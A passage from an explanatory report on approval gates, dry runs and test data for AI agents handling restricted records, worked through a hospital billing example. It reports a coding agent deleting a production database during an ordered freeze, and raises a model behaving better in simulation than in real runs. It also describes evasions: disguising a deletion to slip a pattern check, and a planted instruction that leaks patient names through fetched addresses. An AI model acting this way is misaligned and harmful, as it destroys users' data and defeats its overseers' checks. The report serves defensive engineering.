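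Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The company interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in, but concedes that experienced users may simply have harder tasks, which need more correction. Watching works fairly well for code, which people can test and restore before release. It would work badly for the message to the insurer, because the insurer may already have the file by the time the clerk interrupts.

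Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer that its user can. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules were extremely broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with an allow rule. If they are percentages of all active users, 48% of active users had effectively approved everything in advance. If not, about 24% had.

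25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks and has no automated reviewer. The company also reports that 62% of users had at some point used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure is harder to interpret because it combines users who once silenced prompts for a harmless command with users who never see a prompt.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. These users may still have clicked "don't ask again" for routine commands. The survey did not ask about such allow rules, so it can't show how many of the 63% had also used them to approve risky actions in advance.

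*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how 107 software practitioners answered questions about permissions. Only 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred a request each time. Almost as many, 20.6%, approved requests by default. For this group, approval could be required often and still accomplish nothing.

How often approval is required seems to depend more on the person than on the work. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate, from 1 to 5, how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, including testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The rest reflects particular combinations of developer and activity, other unmeasured factors and noise. If clerks vary as much as developers do, a hospital that leaves the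 settings to its staff will have approval policies that differ from clerk to clerk. It would have to fix the settings centrally to know its gate rate.

The June figures predate a change on 14 August, when Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The company cited, among other evidence, an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The reviewer allows or blocks each call, and the software returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In October the company announced the same default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps, with business customers to follow after their administrators were notified. People in these sessions presumably approve far fewer calls than before, although the company has not published a new rate.

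### Restricted data and dry runs

None of these studies measures how often an agent has to stop for approval when it works with restricted data. The accounting firm KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) comes closest. It offered leaders of large US companies the statement "We are not allowing AI agents access to sensitive data without human oversight." In the second quarter of 2025, 45% chose it, and in the third, 63% did. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) puts the fourth-quarter figure at 60%.

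The 60% figure doesn't establish that 60% of the companies require approval, because "oversight" could mean approving each read, watching the agent or checking a sample of its work a month later. Only 26% of the companies had deployed agents by the fourth quarter, so if the same leaders answered both questions, more than half of the 60% were describing a rule for agents they were still testing or planning. The sample size is also unclear, since the text gives 130 leaders while the data tables list 305 responses.

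Other responses to KPMG's surveys suggest that many companies mean something less strict than approval before each action. In the March *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), 57% of respondents said a person validates the agent's outputs but does not oversee each action or decision. By September, KPMG reported that 49% had defined high-risk scenarios in which they prohibit autonomous AI decisions, but it did not include an updated figure for sensitive data with that result.

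Individual practitioners are stricter, at least in principle. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. But 98.1% were more willing to grant a request when it was read-only, and a request to read a patient account is read-only but involves sensitive data. The published results don't show which factor would decide whether respondents granted access.

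Developers' reported habits are less strict. Wu and colleagues found that 21% of developers often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review. This was the lowest share among the seven types of action in the survey. The highest was 36%, for using the internet and outside services, so the share for personal, customer or regulated data fell between the two. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types without close review more often than the other developers did.

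Anthropic's sample of a million tool calls included a group in which agents retrieved patients' medical records. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude gave this group an average of 4.4 for risk, among the highest in the sample, and 3.2 for autonomy, which means the agents mostly seemed to be following explicit instructions. Anthropic did not report how many of these calls involved a person, and some may have been tests with invented patients.

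None of these surveys reports how often organisations require dry runs, and none of the five categories that Wang and colleagues use to sort security mechanisms covers them. The closest thing in the data is the plan that Claude Code can present for approval before it starts, but a plan only describes what the agent intends to do, and none of these studies reports how many organisations require one.

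A survey that filled these gaps would have to ask about individual agents, since a single organisation may gate one and leave another alone. For each agent that can reach restricted data, it would need at least the following:

- Which data classes can the agent reach, and can it read, change, disclose or delete the records?
- For each of these effects, does the software hold the call until someone decides, does someone check afterwards, or neither?
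- Last month, how many calls and runs did the agent make, how many of them stopped for a person, and how many did the person refuse?
- Can users write allow rules or turn the gate off, and how many have?
- Is a dry run mandatory before first use, after each change to the agent, or before every run? Which effects does it withhold, does it use real records, and must somebody read the preview before the real run starts?

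The monthly counts should come from the software's logs. A billing manager who sees 40 approval requests a day and none of the 1,000 reads could easily believe that a person approves "most" of what the agent does.

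## Running the task without its effects

The term "dry run" covers several methods that differ in what they withhold. The table shows what would happen to the billing agent's calls under four kinds of dry run and two practices that people could mistake for a dry run.

| Method | Reading an account | Correcting a charge | Messaging the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording writes | Happens | Recorded only | Recorded only |
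| Computing a change and discarding it | Happens | The database makes it, then undoes it | Happens, unless something else stops it |
| Working on a copy or branch | Happens on the copy | Happens on the copy | Happens, unless something else stops it |
| Inventing responses | Invented | Invented | Invented |
| Planning mode (not a dry run) | Happens | Described at most | Described at most |
| Log-only mode (not a dry run) | Happens | Happens | Happens |

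### Recording writes instead of making them

In the simplest kind of dry run, software between the agent and its tools lets reads through and stops the rest. Architect's *Dry Run*, the documentation for a command-line coding agent, describes how this works:

1. The software looks up each requested tool in two fixed lists. Tools that read or search files run normally.
2. If the tool can write, the software doesn't run it. It records the tool's name and arguments along with a short description.
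3. The software sends the model a result that is marked as successful and labelled as a dry run.
4. The model continues planning with that result.
5. At the end, the software prints a numbered list of the planned actions.

GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes the same idea in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents in software projects in response to events such as a new bug report. In staged mode, the workflow runs in full, but the software skips every write and puts a preview in the run summary. The preview includes every field the agent filled in, such as the title, text and labels of a new issue, or the line-by-line changes in a proposed code edit. Developers can also stage one type of output and let the others take effect. GitHub suggests starting with staged mode on a real event, adjusting the instructions until the output looks right, and then turning staged mode off.

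A recorded call shows what the agent asked for, which can differ from what the system would have done. An entry like "reverse charge 88213" leaves out the patient's new balance and whether the billing system would accept the reversal. The recorder can supply some of this information by looking up the current record. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents store and delete their memories, has the software compare each proposed write with the current state and show a person the difference.

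The agent's closing summary is poor evidence of what happened. After eight simulated successes, the billing agent may well report that it has corrected eight charges. *AgentTriage* (2026) points out that a model's completion message can't show whether a call took effect or was only proposed, and relies instead on the software's record of calls and results. In a dry run, that record also needs to be labeled as such, because it contains a "successful" result for every simulated write.

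Writes are hard to recognise when one tool, such as a command line, can do almost anything. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) compares two rules for coding agents. One searches the text of each command for nine strings that suggest a write. This rule flags some harmless commands and misses a write by a helper program that the command starts indirectly. The other treats every command as a possible write, even if it only reads. Architect uses the second rule, which is safer, but the agent can't run its tests during a dry run, so it never finds out whether its edits work.

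### Letting the target system compute the change

The system that will carry out a change can often work out what the change will do before making it. Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and other infrastructure, does this with its plan command. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the configuration the user wants and proposes the changes that would make them match. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, offers a server-side dry run. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* explains that the server admits the request, fills in default values and validates the result as it normally would, but doesn't store it.

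Such a preview reflects the system's own rules, so it can reveal an invalid value that a recorder would miss. The preview may also contain restricted data. HashiCorp warns that a saved Terraform plan holds sensitive values in cleartext even when Terraform hides them on screen.

Software can preview a database change with a transaction, a group of statements that the database keeps or discards as a whole. The software opens a transaction, makes the change, reads the result and then rolls the transaction back.

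### An update that would change 812 rows

Suppose the hospital's laboratory sends its charges to the billing database in numbered batches. On 3 November, batch 4470 adds 804 charges for blood counts, one per patient. Batch 4471 then adds eight of them a second time. The billing agent, which in this version of the example writes its own SQL (the standard database language), finds the eight duplicates and prepares one update to reverse them. The software previews it in PostgreSQL, a widely used database:

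```sql
BEGIN;

WITH changed AS (
    UPDATE charges
    SET    status = 'reversed'
    WHERE  charge_code = 'BLOOD-COUNT'
      AND  service_date = DATE '2026-11-03'
    RETURNING batch_id, account_id, amount
)
SELECT   batch_id,
         count(*)                   AS charges,
         count(DISTINCT account_id) AS accounts,
         sum(amount)                AS total
FROM     changed
GROUP BY batch_id;

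ROLLBACK;
```

`BEGIN` opens the transaction. The update reverses every charge that matches the two conditions, `RETURNING` passes the changed rows to the `SELECT`, which counts them by batch, and `ROLLBACK` discards the change. At $30 a test, the reviewer sees this:

| Batch | Charges | Accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4470 | 804 | 804 | $24,120 |
| 4471 | 8 | 8 | $240 |

The reviewer expected eight rows and got 812. The update would have removed the only blood-count charge for 796 patients and both copies for the other eight. The breakdown also shows that this happened because the agent didn't limit the update to the second batch. Once it adds `AND batch_id = 4471`, the preview shows eight charges totaling $240.

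A reviewer asked to approve the update without a dry run would have seen only the `UPDATE` statement, which looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know how many blood counts the hospital did that day. A dry run that only recorded writes would have shown the same text. Even a count of eight reversed charges doesn't prove that the update is right. Those charges could be genuine, so someone still has to look at them.

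The software should issue `BEGIN` and `ROLLBACK` itself and reject any SQL from the agent that ends the transaction. Otherwise, a `COMMIT` in the agent's SQL would make the change permanent before the software could roll it back.

### What a rollback doesn't undo

A rollback restores the rows in the database's tables, but some effects remain.

Databases often number new rows with a counter called a sequence. PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* explains that a number drawn from a sequence is not reused, even if the transaction fails, because otherwise other transactions would have to wait for that one to finish before drawing a number. Suppose each reversal also adds a numbered entry to a ledger, and the next number is 5,001. After a preview of 812 reversals, the next real entry is number 5,813, and an auditor may ask why 5,001 through 5,812 are missing. If the agent's SQL resets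 the counter, the new value takes effect immediately for all transactions and remains after the rollback.

The transaction also locks the rows it changes until it ends. If the software kept the transaction open while the reviewer was at lunch, no clerk could edit those 812 charges. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) adds that long transactions make a database keep old versions of data it would otherwise clear away. The software should therefore save the result, roll back at once and show the reviewer the saved copy.

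Calls to outside systems are the most serious problem. If the billing database emails patients as soon as a charge changes, the rollback restores the charge but can't recall the email or the accounts the agent has already sent to the model's supplier.

### Working on a copy or a branch

The agent can also do the whole task on a copy of the data. Copying an entire database is slow, so some databases offer branches, which are writable versions that share all unchanged data with the original. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a paper on a small database that runs in a web browser, describes a workflow in which the agent creates a branch, works on it in isolation, inspects the outcome, and then either merges the changes into the original or drops the branch. If the original has changed in the meantime, the agent can move the branch's starting point to the latest version.

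On a branch, the agent's later steps reflect its earlier ones. If the billing agent corrects eight charges and then queries the database for the totals, it gets the corrected totals. In a dry run that only records writes, the same query would return the old totals, and the preview would contain a file that the real run would never produce. A branch can also stay open overnight for a reviewer without locking anyone out of the original.

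However, a branch isolates only the database, so the message to the insurer would still go out unless the software also intercepted it. A branch of real accounts also gives the hospital another set of patient records to protect, although it could use masked or synthetic records for some tests.

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at the database company Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks.

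Current databases perform poorly when agents use branches on a large scale. Ang and colleagues tested Neon, Dolt, Xata, Tiger Data and two methods built into PostgreSQL on five agent workloads, including software development and data cleaning. None of the six completed all five workloads within two hours. In a 1,000-step search through possible plans, Neon finished 33 steps because its cloud service allowed only 20 live branches at a time. Dolt finished 170 because its reads slowed as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives matching figures of 3% and 17%, probably from the same experiment, and adds that many systems took seconds or minutes to create a branch.

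These limits would hardly affect the hospital, which needs one branch per run and 20 a day. Even if each branch took a minute to create, the runs would be delayed by only 20 minutes a day in total, and no person would have to wait. A bigger problem is that only Dolt fully supported listing the differences between two branches, and the hospital uses that list as its preview. With the other databases, the hospital would have to write its own comparison.

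Agents that work with files and running programs need a copy of their whole working environment. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured how long two existing products took to save one: 840 milliseconds for CubeSandbox and 1,072 for E2B. Saving the environment before each of the billing agent's 60 calls would add about a minute to a run, while saving it once at the start would add about a second. A method that copied only the files and replayed the agent's earlier actions took 14.2 seconds to restore a saved state. Copying took 4% of that time, and restarting the agent and repeating its work took the rest.

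### Tools that return invented responses

Some products simulate the tools instead of calling them. Salesforce's *Preview and Debug an Agent (Beta)* describes a simulated mode in which a language model makes up what each action returns, based on the developer's description of the agent. This mode can't affect the company's data, and it works before anyone has built the actions. According to Salesforce's *agent preview*, it is the default for agents still in development. Developers have to opt in to the live mode, which runs the real code in a development environment.

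UiPath's *Configuring simulations for agent tools* describes a similar feature that is still in preview. Developers supply example inputs and outputs for a model to imitate, and can simulate some tools while calling others for real. Simulated runs keep the tool's usual guardrails and are labeled in the logs.

With this method, the billing agent would work through 50 invented accounts. The office could check whether it stops for approval at the right points and writes a sensible message, without disclosing any patient's record. But the office would not learn which real charges are duplicates. A simulation can therefore help developers test an agent, but it gives a reviewer no basis for approving real corrections.

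Even as a test, a simulation can make an agent's performance look better or worse than it would be with real tools. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) found that agents performed significantly worse with tools simulated by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, than with real tools. A simulator built for the purpose came close to the real tools. *MCP-Persona* (2026) found that its baseline simulator returned generic errors instead of the real server's specific codes, which is one likely source of such gaps.

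Simulated people tend to make tasks easier for agents than real people do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), an agent completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who volunteered all the relevant information and never got frustrated. Newer models are probably better simulators, and research such as *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests simulators by checking each step against an answer computed by a program. But a simulator can't reliably reproduce the contents of an account whose data it has never been given.

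### Planning modes and log-only modes

In a planning mode, the agent can read but not write, and it describes what it intends to do. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a coding agent's planning stage reads the project folder and lists files, side effects and steps. Only a later stage can change the project. The plan is the model's forecast of its own behaviour, made before the calls that would carry it out. A billing plan might include the step "reverse duplicates from 3 November", which accurately describes both the correct update and the one that would have changed 812 rows.

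A log-only mode tests the access policy instead of the agent. The software lets every call through and logs the ones that a proposed rule would have stopped. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes a similar feature, in which a program that checks incoming requests can allow a request and attach a warning. The hospital could use this mode to count how many corrections a day would exceed a proposed $50 limit. Some policy tools also call this a dry run, which is dangerous because the corrections really happen. Before turning on a setting with that name, an administrator should check whether it prevents the actions or only turns off enforcement of the rule.

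### Why a preview can be wrong

**Made-up results can change what the agent does next.** In Architect's dry run, every write appears to succeed. Suppose the billing system rejects corrections to a month the accountants have closed. In a real run, the agent would get an error and might try something else, such as issuing a refund. In the dry run, it gets a success message and moves on, so the preview omits the refund. The agent might also reread an account after a "successful" correction, find the old balance and make the correction again. The preview would then list the correction twice.

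**The data can change before the real run.** HashiCorp warns that other changes made after the preview can alter what a Terraform plan will do, and advises users to check the final plan again before applying it. In the billing office, a clerk might reverse one of the duplicates by hand after the preview. If the agent then reverses the other copy, the patient has no charge. Even a new preview can be out of date. Terraform has an option that saves time by not checking for outside changes, which HashiCorp says can produce an incomplete or incorrect plan.

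**A dry run can miss the effects of triggers**, which are pieces of code in many databases that run automatically when someone changes a row. A dry run that only records writes doesn't run them, so the preview leaves out what they would have done. Making the changes in a transaction and then rolling it back runs most triggers. But Crunchy Data's *Overview of Trigger Behavior*, a copy of part of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that certain triggers can wait until the end of the transaction, and these never run if the software rolls back first. The PostgreSQL command `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` makes them run before the rollback.

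Triggers can also cause real effects during a preview, such as sending the email to the patient. Kubernetes faced a similar problem with its dry run. *KEP-576*, the design document for that feature, called for developers to check every built-in component that inspects requests and change those with side effects, possibly including the one that enforces resource quotas. Outside programs that inspect requests must declare that they have no side effects during a dry run. If a program that should see the request hasn't declared this, Kubernetes refuses to do the dry run, which seems right because a preview with hidden effects is worse than no preview.

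**The dry run may use different code from the real run.** Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes an older dry run that worked entirely on the user's computer, so it missed errors that only the server could detect. Agent-First CLI's *Faithful Dry Run*, a guide for command-line tool developers, argues that separate code for the dry run and the real run will inevitably diverge. It also notes that some tools check permissions only when they write data, so a preview can list changes that the system will refuse.

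The guide recommends using the same code for dry runs and real runs, with a switch just before each effect, and automatically testing whether previews match real results. It also recommends that each preview state whether the tool checked live data or only its inputs, and flag anything the tool couldn't simulate. This is hard to do fully. In a dry run, GitHub's example of a custom job that sends a chat message prints the message and stops before the sending code, so the preview would look fine even if the chat service password had expired.

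### Transactions for a whole task

Several research systems from 2026 try to avoid these problems by treating an agent's entire task as one transaction. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines the goal as keeping a task's effects only if the task meets its conditions and breaks no rules, and otherwise rolling them back or compensating for them, for example by cancelling a booking.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to a complete dry run. The agent's changes go into a private version of the data, and later reads come from that version, so the agent sees its own work. The system holds outgoing messages in an outbox and records which results the agent used to produce each change or message. At the end, it checks everything together and, if the rules require it, asks a person for approval. It then either applies the changes and sends the messages, or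 discards both.

Checking all the calls together can reveal problems that checking each one alone would miss. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent investigating a service outage reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may include the key. In the billing example, a diagnosis could similarly be copied from an account's notes into the message to the insurer.

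Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks that would each cause a harmful effect. Without protection, the agent caused it every time. Imitations of nine existing kinds of defence, such as sandboxes and output filters, were tested on five tasks each and together stopped 14 of the 45 effects in time. Cordon stopped all 45. The result is strong, but the test was small, and the researchers designed it themselves, partly around the kind of multi-step problem Cordon is meant to catch. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it, so it doesn't seem to succeed by blocking ordinary work.

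Average task time rose moderately, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, when the test approved every request. The researchers' other timings imply that about 12 of the 31.4 seconds were spent waiting for approval. A clerk would need much longer to check eight corrections. Discarding a failed step took a median of 4 milliseconds.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether the software can undo or delay them. It holds irreversible actions, such as emails, until the end and tells the agent that they are queued. In 500 test runs where an email should not go out, for example because an earlier step had failed, Atomix sent none. Without transactions, all 500 went out. In another 500 runs, Atomix sent every email that should go out. The system added about 7 microseconds per step, which is negligible compared with the time a typical tool call takes.

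Atomix is less useful as a preview, because it normally makes reversible changes immediately and undoes them if the task fails. If the hospital's developers classed corrections as reversible, a wrong correction would be live in the patient's account until it was undone, and a clerk might act on it. The classification also has to be right. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified emails, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails were sent.

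Cordon and Atomix cover only the tools that go through them. Cordon blocks an unsupported tool or records that it can't undo the effect, while a call that bypasses Atomix gets no protection. Neither team tested its system on restricted data.

### Why a dry run is no security boundary

A dry run is meant to show what a cooperative agent would do, but it doesn't reliably stop an agent that makes a strange mistake or follows an instruction planted in a document. MetaCPAN's *Claude::Agent::DryRun*, the documentation for an add-on to Anthropic's agent toolkit, warns users not to treat its dry run as a security boundary.

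By default, the add-on allows only listed commands on the command line. Its older mode checks for suspicious patterns instead, and an agent can disguise a deletion by storing the command's name in a variable. Custom tools run normally during a dry run unless someone has listed them as tools that write data, because the software can't determine what they do. If the hospital connected a custom tool for correcting charges and forgot to list it, the dry run would change real charges.

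Reads can also leak data during a dry run. The add-on treats fetching a web page as a read and allows it, but a web address can carry information. Someone could plant an instruction in an account's notes that gets the agent to fetch a page whose address includes the patient's name, which would send the name to whoever runs that website.

A clean dry run also doesn't guarantee good behaviour later. Architect labels its simulated results, so the model can detect that its actions have no real effects. A model that behaves better in simulation could therefore pass the dry run and still misbehave in the real one.

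The hospital should therefore prevent real effects during a dry run by giving the agent a login that can't change charges and blocking its access to email and the web. If the interception then misses a write, the billing system rejects it. A rolled-back transaction can't be protected this way, because PostgreSQL runs an update only if the login has permission to make it. With a branch, the hospital can keep this protection by giving the agent's login permission to write only to the branch.

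## Choosing the data for a dry run

A dry run on real data blocks the billing agent's writes but still sends 50 patients' accounts to the model's supplier and the logs, and parts of them end up in the preview. If developers do 40 dry runs while adjusting the agent's instructions, the agent reads accounts 2,000 times before it corrects its first charge. Testing also lets more people see the accounts. A billing clerk opens them as part of the job, but a developer checking why the agent skipped a charge usually has no other reason to look at one.

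The hospital can reduce this exposure by choosing different data, though each choice hides some of the errors that a dry run should find.

| Data | How the hospital makes it | Remaining exposure | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live records | Uses them as they are, under strict access controls | Every account the agent opens | None in the data itself |
| Masked copy | Replaces names and numbers, shifts dates | Patients with a recognisable history, and names left in notes | Faults in the fields that masking alters |
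| Small sample | Draws a few accounts at random | Everyone in the sample | Rare faults and mistakes of scale |
| Synthetic records | Has a program invent accounts | None, unless the program learned from real patients | Anything nobody thought to include |

### Live records under full controls

Only live records contain every fault the agent will meet in real work. If the hospital uses them, it needs a supplier contract that covers patient data, a read-only login, protected logs and a short list of people who may open the preview. Even with these safeguards, the supplier receives every account.

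OpenSAFELY, the Bennett Institute's platform for research on patient records from general practices in England, lets researchers test code on real records without seeing them (Bennett Institute, 2025). Researchers write their code on their own computers using dummy data. The platform then runs the finished code on the real records inside a secure data centre and shows the researchers only summary results. At least two trained people check any result before it leaves the data centre.

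The hospital could borrow this method. The agent would write its matching query using invented accounts, and the hospital's software would run the query on the real ones. The agent would get back only counts, such as 804 charges in one batch and 8 in the other, while a clerk looked at the real accounts. That would have exposed the faulty 812-row update without sending the supplier any accounts. The method wouldn't work if the agent had to read the notes to judge whether two blood tests were both genuine.

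### A masked copy

To make a masked copy, the hospital replaces names and account numbers with codes and makes details such as dates less precise. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* lists three ways to identify patients despite the masking: finding identifiers that it missed, recognizing unique sequences of events and breaking the codes.

Missed identifiers are mostly a problem in free text. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one trained tool found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while tools that used dictionaries found 97%. A hospital should therefore leave notes out of the dry run if the agent doesn't need them, or else test the masking tool on its own notes first.

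Records can still identify people after every name is removed. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) describes a case in which news reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to hospital discharge records from Washington State. Those records had no names or addresses but showed the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending physician.

*Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability* (Cohen, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest figures. The researchers simulated attacks on the records of 1.9 million patients at the public hospitals of Greater Paris. The attacker knew the target's sex, date of birth, any date of death, the hospitals visited and the dates of each stay. With access to the full dataset, the attacker identified a median of 86% of targets, whether or not the researchers had shifted the dates. This result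 measures the risk from a well-informed attacker, such as a relative or an employer, and is little evidence of how likely a model's supplier is to try to identify patients.

Cohen and colleagues also tested deleting unusual records until every patient resembled at least four others. This removed more than 99% of the records before date shifting and a median of 88% after it. Even if the hospital could do without the deleted records, the unusual ones are probably the most likely to reveal a fault in the agent.

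An agent may identify people without being asked to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of small invented tables, one anonymised and one not, with one person in both. The user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. While answering, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70–80% of cases and GPT-5 in 0–25%, depending on the kind of clue. A privacy instruction cut Claude's average from 77% to 7% and GPT-5's from 13% to zero, but both models then completed slightly fewer tasks. The tables had only ten rows each, so these rates may not carry over to a hospital's database. Still, an agent that works on masked accounts shouldn't also have access to the appointment calendar or the web.

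Masking can also make the test unreliable. In the Paris study, shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, up to 100 days, changed the results of a cancer survival analysis by only about 1%. Date shifts would affect the billing agent's test more. If the hospital shifted each patient's dates by up to 10 days in either direction, the eight duplicate blood counts of 3 November could fall on any of 21 dates. The faulty update would then miss most of them and reverse other patients' charges instead, so the preview would show a different error from the real one. If the hospital shifted every charge separately, the two copies of a duplicate would usually have different dates, and the agent might find no duplicates at all.

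### A small sample

A sample limits how many patients a dry run exposes. Cohen and colleagues express an attacker's chance of success as

P(success) = P(access) × P(unique | cohort)

where the first factor is the chance that the target's record is in the data at all, and the second is the chance that a record in the data is unique enough to identify. In groups of patients with a particular disease, success fell to a median of 0.8%, almost entirely because most targets weren't there. When the attacker already knew that the target was in the group, the median was 100%.

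The hospital should therefore draw its sample at random and keep the list of accounts confidential. If a developer knows that the sample consists of patients who had a blood count on 3 November, and that a neighbour was at the hospital that day, the developer could find the neighbour's record. The formula also assumes masked records. An unmasked sample identifies everyone in it, so sampling works best when the records are also masked.

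Rare faults are easy to miss in a sample. If one account in 1,000 has a malformed date, a random sample of 50 accounts has about a 5% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the hospital would need about 3,000 accounts, which defeats the purpose of a small sample. Sampling individual charges is worse because a random tenth of them would include both halves of a given duplicate pair only 1% of the time. The hospital should therefore sample whole accounts.

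### Synthetic records

One way to make synthetic records is to write a program that fills in random values of the right type. The other is to train a statistical model on real records and have it generate new ones that follow the same patterns.

Made-up records expose nobody, provided no one copies real values into them, which is an easy mistake to make. A developer setting up a simulated tool in UiPath might save time by pasting in a real account as the example. This would disclose the account to the model and probably leave a copy in the persistent logs.

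Records generated by a trained model can reveal something about the patients whose data it learned from. *Should we synthesize more than we need* identifies two main risks: someone could work out that a person was in the original data, or infer a private detail about them. If all the original patients had cancer, learning that a person was in the data also reveals that they had cancer.

Synthetic data can carry a low measured privacy risk. *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services Research* tested synthetic mental health records with simulated attacks on 1,546 real ones. Attempts to single out a patient succeeded in 0.4% of cases using one attribute and 5% using several, and attempts to link records to a patient succeeded in 0.5%. But these figures cover only the attacks that the researchers tried. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for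 Health Research* reports that no robust method exists for certifying that a synthetic dataset is anonymous, which leaves its legal status under HIPAA and the GDPR unclear. *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data*, a review of methods for generating patient histories, found that only 19 studies (53%) addressed privacy.

For the billing agent, the extra realism probably isn't worth the risk. A trained model is good for reproducing averages and trends, but the agent's mistakes depend on oddities in individual accounts, which either kind of synthetic data may lack. OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* warns that its dummy data is often "cleaner" than the real data and may have no impossible dates or missing values. Real records have many such problems. Bennett Institute's *Messy Data to Meaningful Insights* (2026) mentions duplicates, events dated in the future,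 a body mass index of 200 and missing dates stored as 31 December 9999.

Suppose the billing agent treats two charges as duplicates if they have the same account, charge code and service date. Here is what it would do with three pairs of blood-count charges:

| First date | Second date | What really happened | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-11-03 | 2026-11-03 | One test, charged twice | Reverses the duplicate, correctly |
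| 9999-12-31 | 9999-12-31 | Two tests, both dates missing | Reverses a genuine charge |
| 2026-11-03 | 2026-03-11 | One test, charged twice, with day and month swapped | Misses the duplicate |

Tidy synthetic accounts would contain only pairs like the first, so the faulty rule would pass. If the accounts contained no duplicates, even a rule that never matched anything would pass.

The hospital can fix this by planting errors. Its own database staff can count the malformed dates, missing values and repeated charges in the real system, and a program can put the same kinds of error into the invented accounts. Unlike with live data, the hospital then knows the right answer in advance. If the program plants 30 duplicates and the agent reverses 31 charges, at least one reversal is wrong, and nobody has to check a patient's history to find it.

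### How faithfully models imitate tools

A dry run with invented accounts also needs a system to respond to the agent's calls. The hospital could load the accounts into a test copy of the billing system, or have a language model make up the system's responses. ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known early example of using a language model this way. It used GPT-4 to imitate tools so that testers could look for dangerous behaviour in agents without building each tool first.

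*EnvSimBench* tested this approach on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received the current data, a tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and the resulting data. When a call changed nothing, the models almost always predicted no change. When a call changed something, they predicted the new data exactly right only 19–25% of the time, even with reasoning switched on.

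The models were less accurate when more fields changed. In a larger set of 1,300 calls, they were right 53–81% of the time when one field changed, 22–39% with two and 1–6% with five. The scoring was strict, since one wrong field made the whole answer wrong and some fields, such as the time of the change, were impossible to predict. Newer models probably do better, but reversing a charge could easily change five fields: the charge's status, the patient's balance, a ledger entry, the time and the name of the last editor.

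These errors are hard to notice from the replies. Among calls that changed at least three fields, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50–64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. In such a case, the billing agent would read "charge reversed" and continue with an incorrect balance.

Simulated tools do better when a dry run only has to show whether the agent finished its task. In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model judge an agent's work on multi-step tasks. The model recognised 96.7% of the successes when the agent used real tools and 91.3% when it used simulated ones. It caught 87.5% of the failures in both cases, missing about one in eight. GPT-4o, an older model, also raised its score on a tool-use test from 76.9% to 84.6% by practising with simulated tools.

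A simulator written as ordinary code can imitate real tools more faithfully than a model that invents responses. In *MCP-Persona*, a code-based simulator scored roughly three times as high as the baseline on how closely its replies resembled those of real tools. The hospital can use a model's invented responses for early checks, but it needs a test copy of the billing system to check corrections and totals.

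### Keeping test data apart from live data

Using harmless test data doesn't protect the live data if the agent can also reach it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. On the ninth day, according to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some queries returned empty results, and deleted the app's production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

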